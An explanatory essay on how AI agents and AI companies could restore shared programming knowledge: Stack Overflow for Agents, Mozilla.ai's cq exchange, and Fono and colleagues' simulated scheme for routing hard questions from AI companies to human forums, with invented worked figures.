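Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all posted fixes work, and that agents report success for 95% of the fixes that work and 20% of those that don't. After one report of success, the chance that a fix works is 83%. After three independent reports of success, it is 99%. But if all three agents run on the same model and make the same mistake, the chance stays at 83%. The service therefore needs many reports, and it needs them to come from different models or from people.

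It does reduce one of the main obstacles to sharing, the time it takes. In the earlier example of a fault that affects 100 developers, writing up the solution took 20 minutes. If an agent writes the draft and its owner checks it in two minutes, sharing takes the owner a tenth of the time. But the owner still gains little beyond reputation, and a detailed account of a fault may reveal an employer's private code. The company advises businesses that want to keep their knowledge private to use Stack Internal, its paid alternative to the public database it wants agents to fill.

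Velosa's own experience suggests that some of the waste has a simpler cause, which is poor search. Anthropic's coding agent spent 15 minutes on an outdated way of connecting to a database, although someone had posted the solution on GitHub three weeks earlier.

### Who uses it, and who objects

The only published figure on use comes from EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026), which reports that people registered new agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly thanks to a plugin for ChatGPT. That could mean a rise from five agents a day to 50, or from 500 to 5,000, and a registered agent may never post anything. Judging whether the service works would require knowing how many posts other agents have tested and how often an agent's search finds a solution that works.

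PHP Architect's interview *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* includes a discussion by Lato, who works on the service, of why agents use the notes and blueprints more than questions and answers. This makes sense, because an agent that is stuck can keep trying instead of waiting for a reply. The service therefore mostly collects problems that agents managed to solve, and it is least likely to cover the hard cases that need a human expert.

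Stack Overflow's existing contributors disliked the idea. Velosa reports that the announcement had a score of −48 on the site's discussion forum, and that all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company would make money from agents, which don't look at advertisements. Velosa suggests the company could charge for each search, sell a premium version to businesses, or sell the data to AI companies. The launch post somewhat supports the last option, since it promotes the service to AI companies as a record of where models fail and how people fix the problem.

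Contributors also complained that the new posts don't carry a Creative Commons licence. If that is right, the service is a weaker public good than the old site, even if many people can search it today. Anyone may copy the old answers and republish them if the company closes the site or starts charging. Without such a licence, one company would control the collection that agents and their owners build.

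### An open-source version

Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, introduced a similar project called cq in late March 2026, more than two months before Stack Overflow's launch. According to the post that introduced it, *cq*, an agent checks the shared store before starting unfamiliar work, such as connecting to a new service. *cq exchange* describes the hosted version that followed, in which agents propose short pieces of knowledge and their owners accept or reject them in a web browser. Accepted pieces go into the owner's private area. Every agent can also search a separate "Global Commons" for free.

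| | Stack Overflow for Agents | cq exchange at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add public posts | Any registered agent | Mozilla.ai staff only |
| Who checks them | The agent's owner, then agents that try the solution | Mozilla.ai staff |
| Who can search them | Agents registered to a Stack Overflow account | Any agent, free of charge |
| Can others run their own version? | Not offered | Yes, the software is open source |

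Neither project yet offers everything the old forum did. Stack Overflow lets outsiders contribute but keeps more control over the result, while Mozilla.ai's staff write all of its public collection, which is free to search. Mozilla.ai admits that a global collection can't stay relevant if only its staff add to it, and it is working on a way for users to nominate their private entries. Its project had more than 1,100 stars on GitHub, which shows interest but doesn't measure how many agents use it.

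According to *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, *Context Hub* gives coding agents the latest documentation because models that learned from old code often use outdated functions. It can't help with faults that the documentation doesn't cover.

### Letting an AI company ask the questions

In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono and colleagues propose bringing questions back to human forums. AI companies know which questions their models answer badly, and forum users might answer them better. Each week, an AI company would send a forum up to 100 of these questions. The forum would publish up to 50 of them for its users to answer in public. The company would get expert answers to learn from, and the forum would get interesting questions and more visitors.

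The exchange involves no payment. Fono and colleagues worry that volunteers would stop contributing if they saw the forum earning money from their unpaid work, and that a forum that depended on an AI company's money would start to serve the company's interests. The protests of 2024 fit the first concern. However, Stack Overflow already sells its data to AI companies, so keeping this one exchange free of payment might not restore much trust.

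The AI company wants the questions that are hardest for its model, while the forum wants popular ones, and difficulty and popularity are almost unrelated (the average correlation was −0.06). The AI company also doesn't want to reveal everything its model gets wrong, and it doesn't know exactly how the forum chooses questions.

It therefore has to learn from the forum's past decisions. It ranks each question by

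value to the AI company × estimated chance that the forum accepts it

For example, a question worth 100 with a 10% chance of acceptance scores 10, while one worth 60 with a 50% chance scores 30. The company should send the second one first.

Fono and colleagues simulated a year of this, from July 2024 to July 2025, using about 396,000 questions from five Stack Exchange sites. Difficulty again means how hard a question's opening words were for a language model to predict, and popularity means page views. The simulated forum used its own model to predict which questions would be popular. About 85% of the questions the model labeled popular turned out to be popular, but it missed more than half of the popular ones. It also needed retraining every three months. Without retraining, its predictions were worse than guessing by the end of the year.

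They then compared the results with an ideal case in which both sides share all their information and choose the questions together. The ranges cover three language models:

| How the AI company chooses what to send | Forum's share of the ideal benefit | AI company's share |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 14–16% |
| The most difficult questions | 25–31% | 38–50% |
| Difficulty × chance of acceptance | 59–70% | 51–63% |

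When an AI company sends a forum only the most difficult questions, it hurts the forum and also does worse itself, because the forum rejects too many of them. Both do better when the company takes the forum's preferences into account.

The best results, 70% for the forum and 63% for the AI company, came from Pythia, the oldest of the three models. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions, which is the most like a chat assistant, produced 59% and 53%. Fono and colleagues argue that these percentages are probably too low, because they compared each side with whichever ideal solution suited it best. Compared with publishing 50 random questions a week, the arrangement gave the forum roughly 26% to 54% more views, and the AI company 51% to 89% more by its measure of difficulty.

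The simulation tests how to choose questions, but not whether the exchange would produce useful answers. All the questions were real forum posts that people had already read. No AI company submitted questions, no expert answered them, and no model was trained on the results. People might be less willing to read and answer a question from a company. The original asker might also be gone, leaving nobody to supply missing details or try the answer.

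Fifty such questions a week is about 217 a month. If they were added to September's 969, they would make up 18% of all questions on Stack Overflow. Unlike the data licences, the exchange would produce new public answers, so it comes closest to restoring what the forum used to do, provided that enough experts are still there to answer.

### Why an AI company might prefer its own records

Users' conversations already give an AI company a private alternative to the forum. GitHub defines a user's "input" to its AI features to include prompts, attachments, workspace code and conversation history, which together show more of the problem than a forum post usually does.

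Access to these records matters more than ownership. Even where the terms let users keep the rights to what they type and receive, each user has only their own conversations, while the provider has those of millions of people. A developer could publish a solution from their own conversations, but that would take time, as with any forum post. The provider couldn't simply publish all the conversations, because they contain private code and sometimes personal information.

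A public forum also has a disadvantage that the simulation leaves out, because it includes only one AI company. Once an expert answers in public, every rival can learn from the answer too. Each company may therefore wait for another to send the question and reveal its own model's weakness. Individual askers face the same problem on a smaller scale, since a public question mostly benefits others.

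The proposed exchange is small enough that OpenAI or Google could easily afford to pay experts for the answers, and could keep the answers to itself. At an invented price of $100 per answer, 50 expert answers a week would cost $260,000 a year. Fono and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to pay people to produce such data, and that may be true of very large collections.

The exchange would therefore probably cover only problems that an AI company can't solve more cheaply in private. Suppose that 1,000 users bring an assistant problems it can't initially solve, and that 700 of them eventually reach a solution with it. The provider can learn from those solutions without publishing them. It sends the other 300 problems to a forum, which accepts half, and experts answer all the accepted ones. The public gains 150 answers, the provider has those and the 700 private solutions, and 150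 problems remain unsolved.
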